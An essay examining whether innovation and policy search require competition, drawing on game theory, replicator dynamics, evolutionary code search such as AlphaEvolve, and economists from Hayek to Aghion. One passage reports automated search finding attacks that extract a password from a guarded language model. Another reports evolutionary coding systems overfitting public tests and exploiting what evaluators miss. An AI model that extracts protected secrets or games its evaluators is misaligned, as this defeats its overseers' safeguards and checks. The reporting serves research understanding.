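# Whether innovation and the search for good policies need competition

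## What selection, competition and cooperation mean here

Parties compete when one's gain lowers what another can get. Economists, biologists and computer scientists have credited competition with producing new and better ways of doing things. Firms that lose customers improve their products or close, slow antelopes leave fewer young, and game-playing programs get stronger by playing strong opponents. *A new understanding of competition* (2021) traces the same belief outside the sciences, in elections, markets and sport, where even snowboarding and frisbee throwing soon became organised contests.

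Innovation often comes with rivalry, but it may not need it. People and programs also find good ideas by learning from their own mistakes, sharing what they know, and working for a common reward. We need to define our terms before asking whether these can replace competition, because in everyday speech "competition" means several different things.

### Policies and the search for them

A policy is a rule that says what to do in each situation. A government's tax schedule, for example, sets what a person owes at every level of income. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (an "agent") learns by trial and error, a policy is the agent's strategy. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, write it as a function π: S → Δ(A), which gives a probability for every action in the set A in each state in the set S. Rewards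 are numbers, and training pushes the agent to increase their expected total over time, with later rewards counting for somewhat less.

Both uses of "policy" apply in *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), which uses a simulation to study taxation. A few agents gather materials, trade them and build houses, while a "planner" sets the income tax rate for each bracket at the start of every simulated year. Each agent's reward is the change in its own after-tax utility, and the planner's is the change in a measure of social welfare, such as productivity multiplied by equality. The resulting tax schedule is both a government policy and a learned strategy.

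Policy search means trying and improving policies to find one that scores well on a stated measure. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes methods that treat the score as a black box. The program feeds in the numbers that define a policy and observes the total reward, and no explanation of why the policy did well or badly is needed. Some of these methods keep a population of candidate policies, then recombine and randomly alter the better ones to make the next batch. Engineers have tuned the controller of a stirred chemical reactor this way.

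Selection means keeping or copying variants in proportion to how well they do, and dropping the rest. It isn't restricted to living things. In *The Nature of Selection*, written around 1971 and published posthumously, Price (1995) called for a single theory to cover chemical, social, genetic and every other kind of selection, but did not supply one. The selector could be, for example, a predator, a customer, or a line of code that sorts a list.

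### Games of conflict, of common interest and of both

Game theorists use "game" for any situation in which each party's result depends on what the others do. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, whatever one side wins the other loses. In a common-interest game, anything that raises one player's payoff raises the others' too. For example, two drivers meeting on a narrow road both do better if they both keep left or both keep right. Most games fall somewhere between. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) cites a catalogue of the simplest games, which have two players with two options each. Ranking the outcomes from best to worst for each player gives 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. With three players, some pair will usually have a reason to cooperate, if only against the third.

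A count of possible games does not measure how often people meet each one, and Dafoe and colleagues offer the claim that pure conflict is rare in real life only as a belief. They did find, by a rough keyword count, that about 10–15% of the citations that machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers made to multi-agent work went to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers. Machine-learning researchers may favour two-player zero-sum games because they are mathematically easier to solve. This focus means that much of the field's evidence on the value of competition comes from an unusual kind of game.

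A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly, yet all do worse if everyone does. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, give it these payoffs, with A's first in each cell:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
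| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So A does better by defecting either way. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each by cooperating. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) separates two motives for defecting. Greed is the extra payoff from exploiting a cooperator (4 − 3), and fear is the loss a player avoids by not being exploited (1 − 0). Leibo and colleagues count a game as a social dilemma even if only one of these motives is present, so their definition is slightly wider than the one above.

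How much two parties compete can depend on their surroundings as much as on the parties themselves. Leibo and colleagues had two agents collect apples on a small grid for a reward of 1 each. Either agent could also fire a beam, for no reward, that knocked the other out of the game for a while. The agents learned to fire often when apples grew back slowly and less when apples were plentiful.

Self-play means training an agent in games against, or alongside, current or past copies of itself. Zhang, Xu and colleagues use the term this way in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), but *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of programs that combine neural networks with tree search, found no accepted standard definition. Some researchers also use the term when a program tries to beat its own earlier score at a task with no second player. Under the narrower definition there is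 always another player, but it may be a teammate, so self-play need not be zero-sum.

### Ten bridge designs

Suppose a town wants a new footbridge and there are ten designs for it.

An engineer with ten designs for a single site could build a scale model of each, load the models until they fail, and choose the design that carries the most weight for its cost. This is comparison, and because she ranks the designs and rejects nine, it is also selection. But design 4 holds the same weight however good design 7 is, and nobody is worse off when design 4 is rejected. Saying that the designs "compete" for the site is a harmless figure of speech, but it doesn't show that selection always involves competition between parties with something to lose.

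If each design instead belongs to a different firm, and the ten firms bid for bridges across the region, each contract that one firm wins is one the others cannot have. This is competition between candidates. It also changes what the candidates do. Firms may cut prices, copy each other, or hide a bad test result, and a firm with the second-best design may go bankrupt. No one has to rank all ten designs on a common scale, because buyers select among them one purchase at a time.

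Or the town could announce a prize of a million dollars for the best design and invite ten engineers to enter. The engineers are now rivals too, but the town is using the prize to make them work harder than they would for a salary. This is a competitive incentive, meaning that people or agents put in more effort because a prize is scarce. Trees that shade one another compete for light without such an incentive, because their growth doesn't depend on wanting to win.

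An incentive need not come from a rival, either. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, worked this out for pay. In their model a worker acquires a level of skill μ at a cost C(μ), and output is skill plus luck. Two equally able workers face each other for a winner's prize W₁ and a loser's prize W₂. Each acquires skill until a little more would cost as much as it adds to the expected prize:

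C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂) · g(0)

Here g(0) is the rate at which extra skill raises the chance of winning when the two contestants are evenly matched. If a unit of output is worth V, an employer who sets the gap between the prizes at V/g(0) gets C′(μ) = V. A piece rate of V per unit, which involves no opponent, and a suitable bonus for beating a fixed standard both give the same condition.

The equivalence holds in a model where workers care only about their average pay, not how much it varies. Lazear and Rosen also argue that contests might still be worth running because it is often cheaper to see who did better than to measure how much each person produced. On their account, this is why salesmen earn commission while executives compete for promotion. For the bridge, though, the town could create an incentive without a contest by paying every engineer whose model holds a stated load.

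These distinctions are easy to overlook. The economist Friedrich Hayek (2002), in the translated text of a 1968 lecture, listed sporting events, examinations, government contracts and poetry prizes together because he thought it would be absurd to hold any of them if we knew the winner beforehand. But an examination with a fixed pass mark compares candidates without one candidate's pass taking anything from another, whereas a government contract goes to one bidder at the others' expense. Hayek's reasoning also applies to the engineer alone with her ten models, who would not bother to test them if she knew which was best.

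### Sharing knowledge and sharing reward

"Cooperation" can mean sharing knowledge or sharing a reward, and either can happen without the other. People share knowledge when they let others use what they have found, and they share a reward when each member's payoff depends on how the whole team does. If the ten engineers publish their test results but only the winner collects the prize, they share knowledge but not the reward. Scientists who publish openly and then compete for the same post do roughly the same. If the engineers instead agree to split the prize evenly but keep their results to themselves, they share the reward but not knowledge.

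In machine learning, "cooperative" usually refers to the reward. Du and colleagues define the fully cooperative setting as one where every agent has the same reward function. This removes any conflict of interest within the team, but makes it harder to work out how much each agent's action contributed to the team's result, a problem called credit assignment. Two agents with the same reward may still learn entirely separately, without access to each other's experience.

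### The argument for necessity

The case that a search for good policies must involve competition has four premises.

1. Nobody can deduce good policies for complex settings. People or programs have to find them by trial.
2. Trial helps only if better variants displace worse ones.
3. That requires rivals, because only rivalry reveals which variant is better, motivates the search, and keeps supplying new problems.
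4. The rivalry must have real stakes, so that losers lose something that matters to them.

If all four hold, no one can have the benefits of the search without real losers.

Taxation illustrates the premise about deduction. The economist Emmanuel Saez derived a formula for the best tax rates in an economy where the government and each worker make a single decision. The mathematics soon becomes intractable when people make many decisions over time, and Zheng and colleagues note that there are no concrete results for economies with more than two steps. In one of their simulated worlds, where four agents traded over ten tax years, a learned tax schedule beat the Saez schedule by 8% on one measure of welfare and by 12% on the trade-off between equality and productivity. That economy is very small, and they warn against applying their results to any real one.

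The premise about displacement sounds almost self-evident, since an engineer who tests ten designs and then builds one at random gains nothing from the tests. But "displace" could mean only that a worse design is dropped from consideration, or it could mean that the people who made it lose their livelihoods.

Premise 3 joins three claims that have different defenders. Hayek defends the claim that competition reveals knowledge. He held that much useful knowledge is scattered among individuals who could not write it down for a government agency, and who learn where to apply it only when market prices show them what others want and how urgently. The claim about motivation belongs to the study of prizes and promotions. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, illustrate the claim about new problems with a person alone at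 a Go board, placing black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is a ring of stones around the edge, and whoever finds it has nothing more to learn. Adding a second player with white stones produces Go, which has occupied people for millennia. They call a sequence of new problems that learners create for one another an autocurriculum.

Because the premise contains the word "only", a critic has to find a substitute for rivals in all three roles. Showing that an engineer can rank designs without a market is not enough if she has no reason to keep looking or no harder bridge to attempt. The defender, in turn, has to show that the search needs a role that only rivals can fill.

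A person could accept the other three premises and reject the one about stakes, which is stronger. Hayek comes close to it when he writes that competition does its good by "frustrating certain intentions and disappointing certain expectations". The loser in self-play is a copy of a program, but a firm that loses may forfeit its capital, and its staff may lose their jobs.

The argument is that competition is necessary, which is different from claiming that it is sufficient or that it makes the search faster. If competition is necessary, no search succeeds without it, so one clear success without rivals refutes the claim, at least for problems of that kind. Sufficiency would mean that rivalry always brings innovation. A stagnant industry full of rivals would disprove that, but would have no bearing on whether competition is necessary. Competition makes the search faster if it leads to a good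 policy in less time or with fewer trials. A study showing that industries with more rivals file more patents would be evidence for greater speed, but would leave open whether an industry with no rivals could eventually make the same innovations.

Hayek shifts between the strong claim and a weaker one. He calls competition a procedure for discovering facts that would otherwise remain unknown "or at least would not be used", and he asks us to judge markets by whether they do better or worse than the other methods available. He also doubts that anyone could test how well competition discovers things in the cases that matter, because the tester would already need to know what there was to discover. He accepts that the test could be run in an artificial setting where the observer knows the answer in advance, but he thinks the result would be of little interest. Zheng and colleagues ran this kind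 of test on their own search method. In a one-step economy, where Saez's formula gives the best tax rates, the method learned almost the same schedule as the formula's, which gave them some reason to trust it in economies that have no formula.

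## Selection as a method of search, with and without rivals

Selection needs variants that differ from one another. To do more than pick a winner once, it also needs retention, which means that whatever made a variant good carries over to the next round, through genes, a firm's manuals or a saved file. The engineer with ten bridge designs selected only once. If she draws ten variations on the winning design, tests them and repeats the process, small improvements can add up to a design that wasn't among the original ten.

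Darwin described this process in nature as a struggle for existence. The mathematics of selection helps to show whether the struggle is essential.

### The replicator equation

Biologists often describe selection with the replicator equation. In its step-by-step form it reads:

new share = old share × fitness ÷ mean fitness

A variant's share is the fraction of the population it makes up. Its fitness, in the simplest case, is the number of copies that each member leaves in the next round, and mean fitness is the average across the whole population. Suppose there are three variants:

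| Variant | Old share | Fitness | Share × fitness | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.375 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.375 |
| C | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

The fourth column adds up to 1.6, the mean fitness. Dividing each entry by 1.6 gives the new shares, which raise the mean fitness to 0.375 × 1 + 0.375 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.125.

The rise of 0.525 in mean fitness equals the variance in fitness divided by the old mean. The variance, a measure of how much fitness differs across the population, is 0.6 × 1² + 0.3 × 2² + 0.1 × 4² − 1.6² = 0.84, and 0.84 ÷ 1.6 = 0.525. The same rule holds for any shares and any fixed fitnesses. Since a variance is never negative, the mean never falls. It stops rising once all remaining variants are equally fit.

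Whether A, B and C compete depends on whether they take places from one another, which the equation leaves out. Say a population of 100 has plenty of room and starts with 60 of A, 30 of B and 10 of C. The next round has 60 of A, 60 of B and 40 of C. A's share has dropped from 60% to 37.5%, but B and C have not reduced the number of A's. If the habitat holds only 100, A falls to about 38 because B and C have taken some of its places. They are now competing, yet the shares are the same as they were without competition.

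### One learner in place of a population

The same arithmetic appears in Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence:

new probability = old probability × likelihood ÷ average likelihood

The likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if a given hypothesis were true. Suppose the engineer finds a crack in one of her models and has three possible explanations, with probabilities she puts at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The explanations would produce such a crack with probability 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. These likelihoods are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, like the fitnesses above, so her revised probabilities are 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. This is the same calculation as a round of natural selection, although she has no population and nothing is at stake for her explanations. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) sets out the correspondence, in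 which a variant's share is the probability that a randomly chosen individual belongs to it.

Trial and error can also follow the replicator equation. In *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, Börgers and Sarin (1997) studied a model that psychologists had developed in the 1950s, in which a learner repeats actions more often when they have brought high rewards. They showed that in the continuous-time limit, the learner's behaviour converges to the replicator dynamics.

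A simple rule of this kind shows why. A learner chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the actions pay 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. After each choice, the learner moves the probability of the chosen action towards 1 by a fraction equal to the payoff, and shrinks the other probabilities by the same fraction. Averaged over the three possible choices, the change in each probability is:

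average change = probability × (payoff − mean payoff)

The mean payoff is 0.16, so the average changes in probability are −0.036, +0.012 and +0.024. These changes follow the continuous replicator equation, with probabilities in place of shares. A single trial can still move the probabilities the wrong way, since if the learner happens to choose the worst action first, that action's probability rises from 0.6 to 0.64. These accidents average out when each step is very small.

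A single learner can therefore do what a selected population does, but the equivalence has limits. Börgers and Sarin proved their result only under stated conditions. The match with Bayes' rule is narrower still, because it holds only with fixed fitnesses, no mutation and an infinite population.

The infinite population removes luck. In a real population of ten, the only C might die before leaving any copies, however fit it was.

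Mutation matters because Bayes' rule can only move probability among hypotheses that are already on the list. If the engineer has never heard of metal fatigue, updating will not lead her to it. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) gives conditions under which probability gathers on the hypotheses closest to the truth even when none of them is true. Selection without mutation is similarly limited to the best variants already present. With mutation, the equation no longer matches Bayes' rule. According to *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026), it corresponds instead to a calculation that forecasts how a hidden state will change before the next observation arrives.

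The condition most relevant to rivalry is fixed fitness. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) notes that a variant's fitness in the replicator equation may depend on the make-up of the population, whereas the likelihood of a hypothesis doesn't depend on how probable the others are. So the equation doesn't match Bayes' rule when variants affect one another's fitness.

The guarantee of improvement fails there too. Suppose a population is half cooperators and half defectors, and its members meet at random to play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs given earlier. Cooperators average 1.5 and defectors 2.5, so the mean is 2. After one round of selection, cooperators make up 37.5% of the population. They now average 1.125 and defectors 2.125, so the mean has fallen to 1.75 even though selection favoured the fitter variant. Interaction doesn't always lower the mean, since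 variants can also help one another. But the proof that selection raises the mean applies only to variants that don't affect each other's scores.

### What selection learns from a trial

Even if selection doesn't need rivals, it usually takes far more trials than learning from a gradient, when a reliable one is available. Most neural networks learn by following a gradient, a list showing how much the score would change if each number in the network changed slightly. For a network with a million adjustable numbers, one calculation gives a million such rates, each showing which way to adjust its number. Selection uses only the final score. Finding out which of ten designs is the strongest gives about as much information as 3.3 yes-or-no answers (log₂ 10), and it doesn't show which part of the design made it strongest.

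A gradient exists only if small changes to a policy produce small, smooth changes in its score. Reinforcement learning can partly get around this. The agent needs a defined set of actions, but it doesn't need a formula for its surroundings, because it can record its actions and the rewards that followed, then adjust the probability of each action.

Computer code often has neither a smooth score nor a set of actions. Deleting one character can stop a working program from running. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors share one computer's memory and each wins by making the others crash. They used an evolutionary method because tiny edits to a warrior could reverse the result of a battle and the game had no well-defined set of actions to learn over. Selection works in such cases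 because it only requires running and scoring candidates.

### Keeping variants for being different

The simplest way to select is to keep the best candidate, alter it, and keep the altered version if it is better. This method tends to get stuck. Suppose the engineer's best design is a flat beam. She tries an arch, which could eventually carry far more, but her first arch is crude and fails under a light load. If she keeps only the strongest design, she discards the arch and spends the rest of her time refining beams. She has reached a local optimum, a design that no small change improves although a better one exists.

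The replicator equation shows the same problem. Improvement in each round is proportional to the variance in fitness, and selection uses up that variance. Once C has taken over the population in the earlier example, every member has a fitness of 4, so selection can produce no further improvement.

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed a drastic remedy, novelty search, in work published between 2008 and 2011. Their method ignores the score and keeps candidates that behave differently from those already found. If the search had found only beams, it would keep a weak arch, which might later lead to a strong one. The drawback is that the method doesn't favor better versions of the designs it finds.

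Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune's MAP-Elites (2015) combines novelty with performance. The user first chooses a few features that can vary between candidates, such as how much a walking robot uses each leg, and divides the possible combinations into cells. Each cell holds at most one candidate. The program repeatedly picks a stored candidate at random, alters it, tests the result for both its score and its features, and stores it in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a candidate with a lower score. Kumar and colleagues sorted their warriors by how many processes each started and how much of the memory it covered.

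Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, explain the purpose with animals. We may want both fast ants and fast cheetahs, but if we score ants against cheetahs on speed, we will end up with no ants. In MAP-Elites, a new candidate can displace only the occupant of its own cell. Candidates therefore face much less rivalry than in a search where each must beat the overall champion, and MAP-Elites often finds better solutions. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which presents a system that evolves programs, compared two versions of MAP-Elites against a simple rule that admits a newcomer if it beats the worst program in the population. The system surpassed the results of AlphaEvolve, the Google system described below, only with MAP-Elites.

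### Improvement, novelty or both

Dharna and colleagues tested these ideas separately. They had a large language model write policies as computer programs for two-sided games, and compared three ways of searching. The improvement-only method kept one policy per side, and at each step the model received the latest result and tried to write a better policy. The novelty-only method stored every policy that the model judged to be new, regardless of its performance. The combined method also stored new kinds of policy, but when a new policy resembled a stored one, the method kept only the better of the two. As a control, they asked the model for new policies without giving it any results.

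Their first game was Car Tag, in which a fast pursuer that can't turn sharply has 1,000 time steps to catch a slower evader that can turn at will. GPT-4o wrote 250 policies for each side, and the researchers ran each method three times. They measured variety by placing all the policies on a map of 625 cells according to how similar their code was.

The two methods that looked for novelty filled significantly more of the map than the other two (p = 0.004 for pursuers and 0.007 for evaders). Dharna and colleagues then averaged the quality of the best policy in each cell, counting empty cells as zero. The combined method scored highest, but its lead was statistically significant only for evaders (p = 0.02), and this measure favours it because it was designed to fill a map with good policies. In a tournament between each method's single best policies, only the combined method was strong on both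 sides, but the researchers couldn't rule out chance. The improvement-only method produced the highest-rated evader, and even the control produced good pursuers. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o already knew standard pursuit methods from textbooks and published code.

The second game was less familiar to the model. An attacker tries to make a guarded language model reveal a password, through seven levels of defence. All three search methods found attacks that got past each of the first six levels, while the control never beat the fifth or sixth. None beat the seventh, which combined several earlier defences. The combined method again had the highest score for quality and variety together, and this time the difference was statistically significant. The search was for policies that would defeat an opponent, but the defences never changed and the attackers never faced one another. Feedback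 from a fixed test was enough to find attacks that the model didn't produce without feedback.

The source of new variants mattered at least as much as the rule for keeping them. Dharna and colleagues tried evolving Car Tag programs by random edits, without a language model. With general-purpose edits, such as cutting or replacing text, none of the programs ran. With edits hand-designed for the game, about half ran, but they filled only one of the 625 cells. After 100,000 rounds, the pursuers filled four cells and the evaders two.

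### AlphaEvolve: candidates scored one at a time

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve applies selection to programs on a larger scale (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs any candidate and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve builds a prompt from a parent program in its database and some other earlier programs, included as inspiration. A language model proposes changes to the parent, the evaluator scores the altered program, and the result goes into the database. The database's design is based partly on MAP-Elites and on "island" models, in which several populations develop mostly apart.

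Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the previous record of 49 had stood for 56 years. For the matrix work, it started with a program that learned by following a gradient, and evolved that program. One set of changes took 15 successive mutations. The program used the gradient for the detailed numerical work, and selection improved its learning method, which has no usable gradient.

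AlphaEvolve's candidates don't compete in any way that affects their scores. If two programs multiply the same matrices, the number of multiplications one needs doesn't affect the number the other needs. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* describes each new program as an isolated entity that passes through generation and evaluation.

Programs compete to some extent for storage. Novikov and colleagues don't describe AlphaEvolve's database in detail, but *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes the one in OpenEvolve, a similar open-source system. A new program joins its parent's island and goes to the cell that matches its features. If the cell is occupied, the program with the higher score stays. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) uses a similar grid with ten divisions per feature and periodically shows each island the best programs from its neighbours. Two programs in the same cell compete in the sense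 that only one can stay, but neither can act against the other. A database with more room could keep both and use the better one more often as a parent. Since a prompt can include several earlier programs, one candidate's success may also help to improve another's descendants.

In the game Core War, candidates have to beat opponents, so the opponents are part of the test, and a narrow set of them tests candidates poorly. Kumar and colleagues first evolved warriors against a single fixed opponent. Between them these warriors defeated or drew with 283 of 294 warriors written by people, but any one of them defeated only about 28%. When the researchers made each new warrior face all the champions of earlier rounds, the warriors gradually became better all-rounders. Within a round, each candidate fought the same earlier champions and the program compared their scores, but the candidates didn't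 fight one another.

### How much selection contributes

An evolutionary method's success doesn't prove that selection caused it, since the language model already has a great deal of knowledge. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per method for each problem. One method asked a language model for many separate programs and took the best at the end, which matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems. The other repeatedly showed the model earlier programs, chosen at random from those that had run without error, whatever their scores. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six.

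Both simple methods still select, because someone takes the best result at the end, but they don't repeatedly choose the fittest results as parents for the next round. The comparison is rough, as Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, but it suggests that this kind of selection sometimes adds little. Restating a problem could add more. On one problem, where a lower number is better, AlphaEvolve and all three methods the researchers tested had improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers rewrote the problem to allow a wider class of solutions, all three reached 0.3482.

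*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) found the opposite on other tasks. A language model designed what a learning agent would observe and what it would be rewarded for. Thirty separate designs for each of two grid-world tasks led to average success rates of 2.1% and 0.8%, while the best evolved designs reached 97% and 76%. Even the best of the thirty fell far short of the best evolved design. The separate designs had neither selection nor feedback from earlier attempts, so the experiment can't show which of the two made the difference. Repeated rounds probably matter most where a good first guess is rare.

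Evolving systems also waste much of their effort. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs, each of 100 rounds, from four such systems. About 30% of the lines of code the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. The best program at the end of a run was typically only four to six edits away from the starting one, so most of the rounds had gone into branches that did not contribute to it.

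Some of the apparent progress was also limited to the test used to measure it. Pelleriti and colleagues used hidden test cases to rescore programs evolved for coding contests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning that the public score rose without a matching gain on the hidden cases. In its report on AlphaEvolve's general release to Google's cloud customers, InfoQ (2026) warned that the search will exploit anything the evaluator doesn't measure, for example by producing fast code with errors that the tests don't catch.

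Where a sound evaluator exists, a search can therefore find better variants without rivalry, as AlphaEvolve does by scoring programs one at a time. But someone has to write the evaluator. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* assigns that job to the customer, and Novikov and colleagues count the need for automatic scoring as a limitation, because it rules out problems that call for experiments by hand. An engineer can write a program that checks whether a bridge will stand, but it is much harder to write one that checks whether people will want to buy a product that doesn't exist yet.

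## Whether market competition produces innovation

When nobody can write an evaluator in advance, a market provides a rough one, because customers choose whether to buy what firms offer. Hayek thought this was the main reason to have competition, and he complained that other economists had missed it. Their textbooks defined "perfect competition" as a state in which everyone already knows which goods exist, what they cost to make and how much people want them. Hayek argued that competition would be a wasteful way to use this knowledge if anyone already had it.

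### Finding out what people want

Suppose one of the ten bridge firms suspects that farmers would buy a cheap footbridge in kit form. Farmers couldn't have told a government agency that they would buy one, because they have never seen such a kit. The firm makes a few. If they sell at a good profit, other firms move steel and staff into kits. If they don't sell, the firm loses money and goes back to building for towns. Either way, people have adjusted their plans to a fact that nobody knew beforehand.

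Hayek thought prices were useful chiefly for showing people what to make, and only secondarily for getting them to work harder. Economists who study innovation have mostly measured effort, such as research spending, or the patents that result from it. Their findings are much better evidence about whether rivals motivate a search than about Hayek's claim that rivals reveal knowledge.

Hayek called the cost of discovery through competition "considerable", and he described the pressure on people to copy a rival's improvement or lose income as a kind of "impersonal coercion". He defended competition on the grounds that the alternatives do worse, particularly a system in which only producers with official permission may make a good.

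Hayek himself doubted that anyone could test how well competition produces discoveries, which is a problem for that defence. He saw the same difficulty in science, because nobody can prove scientific methods by scientific means. People trust those methods because they have worked better than the alternatives. He thought evidence could settle only whether societies that rely on competition discover more than societies that don't, and he believed history showed emphatically that they do. But market societies also differ from planned ones in their laws, their schools and their freedom to publish, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of competition.

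Much innovation might need only the freedom to try things, which is a weaker condition than competition. A firm with the only licence to sell bridges can still learn from its customers that they don't want kits, but there aren't nine other firms trying different hunches. Writing about poor countries, Hayek stresses that discovery fails if the majority can stop a few people from experimenting. Ten firms with separate territories could all experiment without taking sales from one another, although they would have less reason to copy whichever hunch worked.

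### Inventions and their side effects

Like the kit bridge, most of what Hayek discusses needs no new technology, and he deliberately set aside competition's role in technical progress. Witt (2011), in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, argues that this leaves out the most important part of the subject. He separates situational knowledge, such as which town will pay most for a bridge this year, from technological knowledge, such as how to make a lighter steel. Firms that compete on price reduce one another's profits, then look for new products to restore them. Witt suggests that in the long run the resulting inventions may matter more than efficient prices.

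Their consequences are also harder to foresee. Witt's main example is chlorofluorocarbon gas, which manufacturers adopted as a cheap refrigerant, fire-extinguishing agent and propellant for hair spray. Scientists discovered only years later that it was destroying the ozone layer. Governments usually tax or limit pollution, but, as Witt writes, "what cannot be predicted cannot be taxed, traded, or prohibited", so they could not have acted in time.

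The example shows a weakness in using sales to evaluate inventions. Customers judged hair spray by its price and how well it held their hair. The damage to the ozone layer affected everyone but barely changed sales, much as a fault in a program goes unnoticed if the tests don't cover it. The example doesn't show that rivalry makes harmful inventions more likely, since a monopoly or a state laboratory could have released the same gas.

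### Survival without foresight

A market can select among firms even if nobody running them knows what makes a firm succeed. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, started from the fact that managers face too much uncertainty to maximise profit, because each choice has a range of possible outcomes. Firms survive if they make some profit and disappear if they keep losing money, however carefully they planned.

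He illustrates this with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads chosen at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might credit them with foresight. If the stations move to a different road, the traffic moves too, though no traveller has changed route.

The same thing can happen to an industry. Suppose wages rise, and every manager truthfully tells a researcher that the firm hasn't changed its staffing. Firms that happen to use fewer workers per machine now have lower costs than the others, so more of them survive. The industry ends up with fewer workers per machine, though no manager decided to cut staff.

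Selection of this kind doesn't always need rivals, since a firm can fail through its own choices whatever other firms do. In most markets, though, a firm's profit depends on how it compares with other firms. Alchian likens this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if nobody runs hard. The market therefore selects the best of what firms have tried, which may be far from the best possible. Alchian also notes that a firm improving by small steps can get stuck at a local optimum, where any small change makes it worse off even though a larger one could make it better off.

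Firms can also survive by luck. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops as soon as the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm that has lasted a century may be well run, but we can't tell from its age unless we know how many firms started out with it.

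In Alchian's account, some new ideas arise by accident. Firms copy whatever seems to have worked for others, sometimes copy it wrongly, and occasionally find that the mistake is an improvement, which other firms then copy. Some of the progress in a competitive market therefore comes from knowledge passing between rivals. Competition itself does nothing to encourage this, since each firm would rather keep its methods to itself.

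### Schumpeter and Arrow

Firms also innovate on purpose, and how hard they try should depend on what they expect to gain. Economists have disagreed for decades about whether rivals raise or lower that gain. *Market Structure and Investments* (Lefouili and Madio, 2024) traces the disagreement to two works. Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that large firms with market power are better placed to innovate. Their profits can pay for research, and they keep more of what a new product earns because they have few rivals to undercut them. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist has less to gain from a new product, because it partly replaces one the firm already sells.

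Suppose a monopolist earns 60 a year from its bridges, and a better bridge would earn 100. The monopolist would gain 40 by developing it, while a newcomer who earns nothing now would gain the full 100. If the research costs the equivalent of 70 a year, only the newcomer will do it, as Arrow's argument implies. But if rivals copy the new bridge at once and force its price down, so that the inventor earns only 20, nobody will spend 70 on the research, which is Schumpeter's worry.

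Lefouili and Madio point out that the two arguments are compatible. Arrow's is about competition before the invention, which reduces what a firm earns if it doesn't invent, while Schumpeter's is about competition afterwards, which reduces the reward for inventing. An inventor would therefore have the strongest incentive in a market that was highly competitive until the invention and then protected the inventor from competition afterwards. Patents are an attempt to create something like this.

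Arrow also assumes that the monopolist is safe from newcomers. If someone else might bring out the better bridge and take all its customers, the monopolist is choosing between 100 and nothing, and has as much to gain as the newcomer. The threat of a rival may then encourage innovation as much as an actual rival would. Even a perfectly safe monopolist will pay for any research that costs less than 40, so its weaker incentive may reduce or slow invention but doesn't end it.

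### Leaders, laggards and tied firms

In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) combined both effects in one model and concluded that innovation should be highest at a moderate level of competition. A graph of innovation against competition would then look like an "inverted U".

In the simplest version of the model, each industry has two firms, which are either tied or one step apart in technology. When one firm is ahead, it earns a profit of 1 and the other earns 0. Tied firms earn p each. If they cooperate perfectly to keep prices high, they split the profit a leader would earn, so p is 0.5. The harder they compete on price, the closer p gets to 0.

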